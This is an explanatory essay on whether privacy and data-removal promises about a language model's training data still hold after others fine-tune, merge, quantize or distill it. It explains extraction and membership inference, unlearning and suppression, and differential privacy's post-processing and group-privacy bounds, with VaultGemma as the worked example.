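# Which privacy and data-removal guarantees survive arbitrary downstream fine-tuning

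## What is promised about training data, and what happens to a model after release?

A large language model is a computer program that developers train to predict text. The training data includes large numbers of web pages, books, code, forum posts, and sometimes private documents such as emails or medical notes. Some of that text identifies people or belongs to someone, so developers make promises about it. They may promise that the finished model does not reveal whose data it was trained on, or that they have removed one person's records from it. A privacy or data-removal guarantee is such a promise backed by an argument for why it holds, ideally a mathematical proof.

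Such a promise normally concerns the specific model that the developer trained and perhaps tested. After release, other people change that model and put the changed versions into use under new names. Whether the promise still holds for those versions depends a good deal on what kind of promise it was.

### How a model is made, and then remade

A large model contains billions of numbers called weights, which are all it keeps of its training. It has no separate store of documents. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in long stretches of text, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The model the developer releases is called the base model, and the promises concern its training data.

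Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training a low-rank adapter uses fewer resources because the base weights stay frozen. The adapter adds a correction ΔW to a weight matrix W, and ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 needs 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters are now the usual choice. An undated tally by Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lists 134,553 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family, of which 94,320 are adapters. Anyone who downloads an adapter as a separate file also has the unchanged base weights and can remove the adapter.

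Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any training. In the simplest form, each new weight is an average of the old ones, and the average can be weighted. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which uses refinements of plain averaging, merges two descendants of one model in shares of 50/50 or 25/75. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. The rounding does little damage. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports a relative error of roughly 0.1–0.3% per step when repeatedly merging adapters into a 4-bit model.

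Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, without necessarily copying its weights. The student may learn from text that the teacher wrote or from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token, and it can have a different size and design. Because students need not inherit weights, catalogues of model families tend to miss them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, counted a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights and then added training, quantization or merging. That definition is too narrow for a promise about training data, since a teacher's outputs may carry information about the data it was trained on.

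All of these are downstream modifications, and people apply them on top of one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the public descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 across five generations. A Hugging Face report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by about 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba's own figure was above 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody, including the developer, can recall a model's weights once they are released.

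Keeping a model's weights private reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid interface, and anyone who can collect its answers can try to train another model on them, which is called distillation.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Models retain some of their training text closely enough to repeat it, but not most of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights hold that piece in some form, and extraction is getting the model to reproduce the memorized piece in its outputs.

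The standard way to attempt extraction is to split a known passage in two, prompt the model with the first part, and check whether it continues with the second part word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates the procedure with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a good model can complete a short common phrase without having memorized anything. The text must also come from the weights, so a chatbot repeating a sentence the user supplied is not evidence about its training.

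A model can memorize a passage and still never output it. It writes one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities of the candidates, so the chance of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if the correct next token has a probability of 0.38 at each of 50 steps, the chance of producing all 50 is only about 10⁻²¹. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that somebody would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage even once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

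A comparison with text the model cannot have seen makes it reasonable to call such a passage memorized. Cooper and colleagues paired each book from a model's training data with a newer book by the same author, published after the training data ended. After they removed quotations from older sources, no passage in the newer books scored above 10⁻²¹. If a passage from an older book scores higher, the most likely reason is that the model trained on it.

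The low probability applies to one version of the model, and further training can change it. If fine-tuning raised the average probability per token from 0.38 to 0.99, the model would produce the same passage in about three attempts out of five. Whether fine-tuning does this in practice has to be tested, but the arithmetic shows why the claim that nobody has managed to extract a passage applies only to a particular model and a particular way of prompting it.

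In membership inference, unlike extraction, the person testing the model already has the record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. With the weights, they can compute the passage's probability in a single pass and compare it with the probabilities of similar passages the model never saw. So the passage with probability 10⁻²¹, which sampling has almost no chance of extracting, may still be easy to identify as training data. Revealing membership can itself cause harm. If a model's training data consisted of letters from one clinic's patients, showing that a person's letter was among them shows that the person was a patient.

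A convincing extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it was not. The text may have been there and left no strong trace in the model, or the model may have memorized it in a way that the chosen prompts do not elicit.

### Three promises, and one that people mistake for them

The most demanding promise is that nobody can tell whether a given record was used in training. It covers every record from the start, including those of people who never make a request. Differential privacy formalizes this promise by bounding how much any single record can change the outcome of training. If the promise is strong enough for a record, it also largely rules out recovering that record's text, at least when the text is too distinctive to guess, because anyone who extracted a long and unusual letter from the model would learn that the letter was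 in the training data.

A developer may instead promise only that nobody can recover the text. This promise is weaker, as the passage at 10⁻²¹ shows, but closer to what most people worry about. It is also harder to define than it looks, because someone has to specify how long a stretch of text counts, how close the match must be, and how many attempts an attacker gets.

A person or publisher may ask a developer to remove certain data from a model that has already been trained. The data to be removed is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The developer can easily delete the forget set from its disks, but the weights contain no corresponding entry to delete, because training spreads each document's effect across them and mixes it with the effects of others. The developer can always train a new model on the retain set alone, though this is very expensive. A model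 trained this way is a reference model, and removal has succeeded if the original model, once changed, is nearly indistinguishable from a reference model. Trying to meet this standard by changing the trained model, instead of retraining from scratch, is usually called unlearning.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same retain set end in different weights. The comparison is therefore between the range of models that unlearning might produce and the range that retraining might produce. A model trained under the promise that nobody can tell whether a record was used is already close to the reference model for any one record, because its training kept each record's effect within a small bound. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting one record then requires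 no change to the model. The bound loosens as the forget set grows.

Removing data from a model's training set does not guarantee that the model will never output that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number. A developer can delete every document that contains the number and retrain from scratch, and the model may still sometimes produce it because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. The developer has kept the promise of removal, though the person whose number it is may disagree.

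Another promise is that knowledge of a topic, such as how to make a certain toxin or who Spiderman is, has been removed from a model. Researchers call this "unlearning", but they use the same word for undoing the effect of particular records, which causes a lot of confusion. Triantafillou and colleagues propose keeping "unlearning" for topics and using "untraining" for records. If a model trained on a thousand news articles about an earthquake, untraining one of them should barely change its knowledge of the event, since a model retrained without that article would still learn about the earthquake from the others. To remove the topic, the developer would have to match a model that never trained on any of the thousand, and would first have to decide which documents are about the topic. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a photograph of somebody in a Spiderman costume at Halloween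 counts as being about Spiderman.

The opposite mistake, taking suppression for removal, is more serious for privacy. A developer can train a model to answer "I don't know" about a topic, or put a filter between the model and its users. The model then behaves as if it did not know, but its weights may still hold every record. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts existing methods by whether they aim at removal or only at suppression, and adds that methods meant to remove may in fact suppress. Suppression may be enough for some purposes when a company runs the model on its own servers, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave the filter out.

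### What it means for a promise to survive

A promise survives arbitrary fine-tuning if it holds for every later version of the base model, however a third party produces it and whether or not they mean harm. It must hold when a hospital tunes the model on its own discharge letters, and when someone chooses fine-tuning data to recover text from the original training set. It must also hold for merges, quantized copies, distilled students, and anything made from those.

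No developer can meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because a third party can always find a deleted article on the web and fine-tune the model to recite it. Anyone can also reteach a deleted topic from a textbook. A sensible version of the requirement therefore covers only what the fine-tuned model derives from the base model's training data. For removal, the test is to compare the unlearned model with a reference model that never had the forget set, supposing that a third party fine-tunes both in the same way. The promise has survived if the third party gets nothing from the unlearned model that it could not get from the reference model. For example, suppose somebody fine-tunes both models on the first half of a deleted document and then asks each for the second half. The reference model may guess some of it, and the unlearned model should do about as well but no better.

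The corresponding test for removing a topic is how hard it is to restore the knowledge. If a few minutes of fine-tuning can restore what a reference model would need months to learn, the topic has not been removed in any sense that matters after release.

The requirement covers every later version of a model, and nobody can check those versions one by one. *Spanner* (2026) counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026. More than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parentage, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (2026), so a developer often could not tell which of them descend from its own. The site also doesn't include copies that people modify on their own machines, or versions that haven't been made yet.

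## Why does differential privacy survive any later fine-tuning?

Nobody can check every model derived from a base model, so a guarantee that covers them all must depend on something that later changes to the weights cannot undo. Differential privacy meets this requirement because it is a property of the base model's training procedure, which a third party cannot alter by changing the weights afterwards.

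### The definition

Differential privacy compares training with a record to training without it. Let D be a training set, and D′ the same set with one record added or taken out. M is the training algorithm. It makes random choices along the way, so M(D), the weights it produces from D, differs from run to run. S is any set of possible weights, for example all those that complete a certain patient's letter when prompted with its first line. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ and every S,

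Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr is the probability over M's random choices, and e is about 2.718. If δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. D and D′ can swap places, so the same limit applies to how much less likely the record can make an outcome. At ε = 0 no record makes any difference, so the weights do not depend on the data, and the model is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 2 the factor e^ε is about 7.4.

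The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the ratio limit. It has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full. Each record has only a 1/n chance of exposure, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/n, even though it always exposes somebody.

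A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the definition with a single answer. Each respondent is asked about illegal drug use and secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes or no based on the second flip. A drug user then answers yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. Neither answer is more than three times as likely from one as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, as privacy blogger Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*. Further analysis of an answer cannot reveal more about the respondent than this bound allows.

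### Training with clipping and noise

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) present differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence at every training step. They explain that training a model as usual and adding noise to the finished weights fails because in general nobody has a tight bound on how much one record can change a neural network's final weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

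Each step begins with a random batch, which includes each of the N training examples independently with a small probability q. For each example i in the batch, the algorithm computes a gradient gᵢ. This is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the model's error on that example changes as that weight changes.

Ordinary training averages the gradients and moves the weights accordingly. An unusual example, such as a letter full of rare names, can have a very long gradient and pull the weights strongly toward itself. DP-SGD therefore clips each gradient to a maximum length C before combining them:

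ĝᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.3 stays the same. Adding or removing one example can now change the sum of the gradients by at most C.

Next, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve, to every entry of the sum. The noise has standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. The algorithm divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size L = qN and updates the weights θ with a step size η:

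θ ← θ − η · (1/L) · (Σ ĝᵢ + noise)

Each example contributes at most C to the sum, and every entry of the sum has noise of size σC, so a single example's contribution is hard to detect. Patterns that many examples share, such as grammar, add up across the batch and stand out from the noise.

Each step still reveals a little, and the developer has to account for the total. Random sampling reduces the total because a given example is absent from most steps and an outsider does not know which ones. The privacy bound that can be proven also depends heavily on the accounting method. For the same training run, with sampling rate q = 1%, noise level σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues' method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 1.26 means that no outcome is more than about 3.5 times as likely with a record as without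 it, while 9.34 would allow a factor of over 11,000.

The resulting guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the weights and controls all the other training records. DP-SGD also works for fairly large language models. Google trained VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, for 100,000 DP-SGD steps with about 518,000 text sequences in each (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

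### The post-processing theorem

Anyone who holds the base weights can fine-tune them, so an attack on a fine-tuned version is also an attack on the base weights, with fine-tuning as its first step. Differential privacy limits every attack on the base weights, including those that begin with fine-tuning.

By the post-processing theorem, if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any map that does not go back to the protected data, then g(M(D)) is also differentially private with the same ε and δ. The proof here adds δ to the one in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024).

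Suppose first that g is deterministic, so the same base weights always lead to the same result. Take any set S of possible fine-tuned models, and let T be the set of all base weights that g turns into a member of S. The fine-tuned model is in S exactly when the base weights are in T, so

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]
≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle line applies the definition of differential privacy to T. T may be too complicated to write down, but the definition covers every set of weights, so the proof does not depend on what g does.

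Fine-tuning involves randomness because it shuffles the data and often starts an adapter from random numbers. We can put all of this randomness into a variable r, drawn independently of the original training, and write the map as g(w, r), where w is the base weights. For each fixed r, the map is deterministic, so the inequality above holds with the same ε and δ. It therefore still holds when we average both sides over r, which gives the probabilities for the randomized map.

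Researchers already rely on the theorem during training. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller uses the noisy updates to adjust the training settings. *Dual-Priv Pruning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) inspects each noisy gradient and applies it only to the parts of the model where the signal looks strong enough. Neither operation increases ε, because both start from numbers that already contain the noise.

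The theorem applies directly to full fine-tuning after release. The map g takes the base weights, runs any number of ordinary training steps on the third party's data, and returns new weights. The third party does not have to clip gradients, add noise or even know that the base model has a guarantee. The guarantee does not protect the third party's own fine-tuning data, because they are part of g. For adapters, g returns a separate file of corrections. The bound covers that file and the base weights together, so it still holds if a user detaches the adapter.

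Quantization is the easiest case, since rounding to fewer bits is usually a fixed function of the weights. The theorem also allows much more elaborate operations. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, save snapshots of a model during private training and use a matrix decomposition to find the main directions in which its weights moved. The decomposition adds no privacy loss, but a second round of training on the private data does, so they split the total ε between the two rounds.

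A chain of modifications is equivalent to a single function, so the guarantee does not weaken from one generation to the next. The chain can include merging and distillation, as long as they do not use the protected data either.

Prompting is also post-processing, because an answer is a random function of the weights and the prompt, and so is a collection of a million answers. Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy, but they mean answers computed from the data. DP-SGD uses the data only during training, and the developer has already accounted for the resulting privacy loss. Every later answer is computed from the weights. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) extends this reasoning to whole datasets of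 generated text, which have the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the privately fine-tuned model that produced them.

### What the later computation may know

The map g may be random, but it must not access the private input except through the differentially private output, as *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the condition formally. Let X be the released weights and Y the later version. Then D, X and Y must form a Markov chain, D – X – Y, which means that for any given X, the distribution of Y does not depend on D.

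Fioretto and colleagues call such a map "data-independent", but whoever applies it may know the record in question and even train on it. Suppose Anna wants to know whether the base model's developer used a post from her blog. A stranger copies the post and fine-tunes the model until it reproduces the text. The stranger would have done the same if the developer had left the post out, so this output is no evidence about the original training set. The stranger may also probe the base model first, come to suspect that it was trained on Anna's post, and fine-tune on the post for that reason. The map is still data-independent in this case, because the suspicion came from the released weights.

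The map may also use any amount of outside data, because differential privacy assumes nothing about what other data exists. Older privacy methods often failed when someone combined the released data with another source. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released health records of state employees after removing names and addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20, matched it to the records by birth date, sex and zip code, and found the governor's medical record. Matching the two lists was post-processing, and the agency's method gave no protection against someone who had the second list.

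The condition fails if information about the original training set reaches the later version by another route. Suppose an employee leaks the training set and somebody fine-tunes the model on a sample of it. Anna's post can be in that sample only if it was in the original set, so the fine-tuned model may reveal what the base weights did not. The developer also breaks the condition by resuming training on the same data, and then has to add the new privacy loss to the old one.

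One step in DP-MIND falls outside the theorem. The system replaces words in a user's document with noisy substitutes before a remote model reads it. Software on the user's machine then repairs the model's answer, using a private record of which substitute stands for which original word. The theorem covers the remote model's answer but not the repaired one, which depends directly on the original document, so the guarantee would not protect a user who published the repaired answer.

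The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. A developer may pretrain a model without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) tested models made this way and found that they still revealed which records were in the pretraining data. A person whose record was in both datasets does not get the promised protection either, because pretraining used that record without clipping or noise.

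### What ε = 2 guarantees

Suppose ε = 2, δ is small enough to ignore, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a certain letter was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the weights multiplies these odds by the probability of getting such weights with the letter divided by the probability of getting them without it. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e², about 7.39, so the attacker can reach odds of at most 7.39 to 1, or a probability of about 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%. As Ted points out, these bounds hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

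So 88% is far from certainty, but it is also a big change from 50%. The bound looks more reassuring for an attacker who wants to pick out members from a large group without accusing many people wrongly. Kairouz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the two error rates of every membership test. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a convenient form of it:

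share of members found ≤ e^ε · (share of non-members wrongly flagged) + δ

A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.74% of members. With 100,000 people in each group, that is 100 non-members and at most 739 members. Flagging people at random at the same rate would find about 100 members, so an attacker may learn something from the model, but not enough to identify most members.

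The bound on membership also limits an attacker's chance of recovering training text. Suppose one training record contains a random 16-digit number that appears nowhere else. With a model trained without that record, an attacker has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of guessing the number in one attempt. With a model trained on it, the chance is at most 7.39 × 10⁻¹⁶ + δ. If δ is 10⁻¹⁰, this bound is about one in ten billion, and nearly all of it comes from δ.

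A δ above zero also means that the 88% is not quite absolute, since a rare training run may produce weights that reveal more. The definition implies that, if the letter was in the training data, an attacker who starts at 50% has a probability of less than 6δ of justifiably ending above 90%. For δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is below one in a billion.

All these limits hold for every later version that meets the condition. The 88% and 0.74% do not change even if someone fine-tunes the model for a year, using a method not yet invented, solely to expose the letter. Comparing a thousand fine-tuned versions does not help an attacker either, because together they are still a function of the same base weights. The figures assume that the letter is a single record, and the guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in many records.

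### Why a low extraction rate does not carry over

Many developers report a measured extraction rate instead. The VaultGemma team ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages. They used 50 tokens from each passage as the prompt and counted a match if the output was identical to the next 50 tokens or differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some, with lower rates in newer models.

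Suppose an ordinary model also scored zero. In the terms of the proof, the test checks whether the base weights belong to the set that reproduces a sampled passage when prompted with the 50 tokens before it. An attacker who fine-tunes the model before prompting it is testing for a different set, the base weights that reproduce the passage after fine-tuning. Differential privacy bounds the probability of every set, including both of these. The ordinary model's score is a measurement on the first set only, and it would not bound the probability of the second unless somebody could show how the two are related.

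A counterexample shows that no post-processing theorem for extraction rates can exist. Suppose a model recites a thousand documents, and someone shuffles the rows of its last layer so that each token's probability goes to some other token. The model now outputs nonsense, so its extraction rate is zero. Reversing the shuffle is a deterministic map of the weights, and it makes the model recite all thousand documents again. No developer would release the shuffled model, but a theorem that covered arbitrary later changes would have to cover reversing the shuffle.

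Only experiments can show how much training text fine-tuning brings back. VaultGemma scored zero on a memorization test, but its differential privacy guarantee does not depend on that result and also covers any model fine-tuned from it.

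## What does differential privacy leave uncovered, and what does it cost?

A differential privacy guarantee covers one record in one training run. A document that appears seven times in the training data, or a person who has written on the web for twenty years, may get far less protection than the value of ε suggests. VaultGemma is the best model for working out how much less, and nearly the only one. Google trained it with differential privacy from the first step and published enough detail to check the arithmetic. According to Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card, it was the largest open model of its kind when it was released in September 2025. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used it a year later as their example of private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, and nobody seems to have released a larger one since.

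### What counts as one record

*VaultGemma* reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words. The sequence is the privacy unit, so D and D′ differ by the addition or removal of one sequence. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together into one. A short letter is still covered, because removing the sequence also removes the letter. But a court judgment of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, and the guarantee at ε = 2 covers each of them separately, not the judgment as a whole.

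When Google announced *VaultGemma*, it explained that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. So the guarantee protects a woman whose illness comes up in one forum post, but may not protect her if forty posts discuss it.

Google also wrote that user-level differential privacy is the better choice when a developer can tell which data belong to which user. D and D′ then differ by everything that one person contributed, so a company training on customers' emails could cover all of a customer's emails at once. User-level privacy is harder to achieve. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of the dataset must then be the number of people, not the number of examples, so the noise has to hide a larger contribution among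 fewer contributors. It may be impossible for web text, because nobody can list every page that mentions a given person, and other people wrote many of those pages.

VaultGemma's stated δ is slightly above 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences, although it should be far below. The training mixture has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. McKenna and colleagues call a δ of about 1/n a common choice. The stated (ε, δ) guarantee is weaker than it looks, but the privacy protection from the training itself is probably not, because a run with Gaussian noise also satisfies the definition at smaller values of δ, with a somewhat larger ε.

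One component falls outside the guarantee altogether. VaultGemma uses the same tokenizer as Google's other models, and Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy.

### Seven copies of one document

Google sampled documents from its sources according to their quality, and a document from a favoured source could appear in VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee applies to each copy separately, so comparing VaultGemma with a model that never saw a document that appeared seven times means removing seven records.

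Let D₀ be the training set with all k copies, D₁ the same set with one copy fewer, and so on down to D_k, which has none. Each set differs from the next by one record, so the definition applies at every step:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ
≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ
…
≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ

This result is called group privacy. With ε = 2 and seven copies, ε becomes 14, and the factor e^ε rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. The table gives the highest probability an attacker can reach after seeing the weights, ignoring δ.

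| Copies | ε | Factor e^ε | Attacker starts at 50% | Attacker starts at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

A limit of 99.99% is too weak to be useful. The bound permits a membership test that finds every member and wrongly flags only one non-member in a million, though such a test may not exist.

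Text that is nearly impossible to guess keeps a little more protection. Suppose the seven copies contain a random 16-digit number. An attacker's chance of getting it in one attempt is at most 1.2 million × 10⁻¹⁶ plus the new δ, which totals about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly one in 50,000. Nearly all of that comes from δ. At thirteen copies, the new δ exceeds 1, so every algorithm satisfies the inequality and it rules out nothing.

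The calculation is somewhat pessimistic. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, notes that the general rule ignores how the algorithm works and so is unlikely to be tight for DP-SGD. When he computed the group guarantee directly for a standard image-training setup, holding δ fixed, ε grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, whereas the general rule has it growing exponentially. A similar calculation for VaultGemma might keep δ small, which would help with the 16-digit number. It would not help with membership, because Ganesh treats k times the single-record ε as the lowest possible value for k copies, which is still 14 for seven copies.

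### Text that many pages repeat

VaultGemma scored zero on an extraction test whose passages its team drew evenly from across the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that such a sample consists mostly of text that appears once, which models rarely memorize even without differential privacy. They tested text that appears often instead.

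Diwan and colleagues took their passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile, an open collection of training text for language models. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile. Wherever its first half appears in the Pile, the same second half follows, and that second half neither repeats the first nor consists of repeated words. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokenizer, 14,460 passages were left. The researchers gave each model the first half of each passage and counted exact completions.

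| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | not tested |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages word for word, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. Both models were trained on the same data mixture, but Gemma 2 2B has twice as many weights, and larger models memorize more, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of differential privacy. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect either.

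None of this contradicts the guarantee. If a software licence appears in ten thousand training sequences, the guarantee compares VaultGemma with a model trained without one of them, and that model would still learn the licence from the other 9,999. Both models would reproduce it, so the ratio of their probabilities of doing so is close to 1, well below the permitted 7.4. DP-SGD lets a model learn whatever many examples share, and it cannot distinguish grammar from a phone number copied across hundreds of pages.

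Given the first 20 characters of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, VaultGemma produced the other 20. There are about 10²⁴ possibilities for those 20, so the model did not guess them. If the differential privacy guarantee holds as stated, the hash must have been in many training sequences.

Nobody outside Google can confirm this, because Google has not published the corpus. A passage with five copies in the Pile could have any number in VaultGemma's training mixture, including none. An outsider therefore cannot work out the group bound for any of the 14,460 passages, or even be sure that the model saw the more predictable ones. The real evidence against the guarantee would be VaultGemma reciting a long, unguessable passage that occurs in only one training sequence, and only someone with the corpus could establish that.

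Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", and two of the answers (1%) matched real people, one of them a council employee called Mark Brown. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, and it is probably weaker than the 1% suggests. Six templates and ten first names make only 60 different prompts, and the repeats added no evidence because the model was set to always give the same answer to the same prompt. A model that has learned how councils form their email addresses will also sometimes produce a real one without having memorized it.

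### Two models from the same data

When a developer uses a record more than once, the composition rule bounds the total privacy loss. If one algorithm is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, then releasing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. Zheng and colleagues state the rule for any number of releases. When δ is zero and the two runs draw their noise independently, the rule holds because the probability of a given pair of models is the product of their separate probabilities, and one record can change the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂.

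A developer that trains two models on the same data, each at ε = 2, guarantees the people in that data only ε = 4 overall. If it trains a new model every year for five years, the ε values add up to 10, which allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still rises with each model. The post-processing guarantee doesn't prevent this, because each training run uses the original data again.

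If the other model was trained without differential privacy, it has no finite ε, so the sum isn't finite either. This is true for VaultGemma, because Google trained it on the data mixture of the Gemma 2 series, whose weights were already public. Someone who wants to know whether a certain letter was in that mixture can examine Gemma 2 instead. VaultGemma's weights still reveal very little about any one sequence, but that changes little for the people whose text is in the mixture as long as anyone can download Gemma 2.

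The same problem can affect models fine-tuned from VaultGemma. If someone fine-tunes VaultGemma on text generated by Gemma 2, the new model depends on the original data through both VaultGemma's weights and Gemma 2's text, and VaultGemma's bound covers only the first. The person doing the fine-tuning may not know that the two models share their training data.

### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

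Applying DP-SGD only when fine-tuning an ordinary base model avoids the expense of private pretraining, and Google now offers tools for this. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a conference talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026), describes the complete procedure for the Gemma family and defines the threat as extraction of the fine-tuning dataset.

The definition shows why the guarantee covers only that dataset. M is now the fine-tuning algorithm, and D and D′ are two versions of the fine-tuning data. The base weights are the same in both cases, so the guarantee doesn't limit what they reveal. For example, fine-tuning that leaves every weight unchanged has ε = 0, the strongest guarantee possible, but the resulting model retains everything the base model memorized.

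An early demonstration, *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, measured how much a fine-tuned model reveals about its pretraining data. The researchers pretrained 129 small image classifiers, each on a random half of a public set of labelled photographs. They then gave each classifier a new final layer and trained it on a related task, such as sorting photographs into broader categories. The attacker could see only the probabilities that a fine-tuned model assigned to the new categories. For a given photograph, the attacker took 128 of the models, about half of which had been pretrained on it, and learned how the probabilities differed between the two groups. The attacker then used that difference to judge whether the remaining model had been pretrained on the photograph.

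The traces can be indirect. A second experiment, with other photographs, included a picture of a dugong, a sea mammal for which the fine-tuned models had no category. Models that had seen the picture in pretraining were more confident than the others that it showed an elephant or a platypus.

When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members, the attack found 5.7% of the pretraining photographs after ordinary fine-tuning on the broader categories, and still found 3.3% after private fine-tuning at ε = 0.5. Random guessing would have found 0.1%. A variant of the attack found 3.4% of the pretraining passages of a language model with 283 million weights after ordinary fine-tuning.

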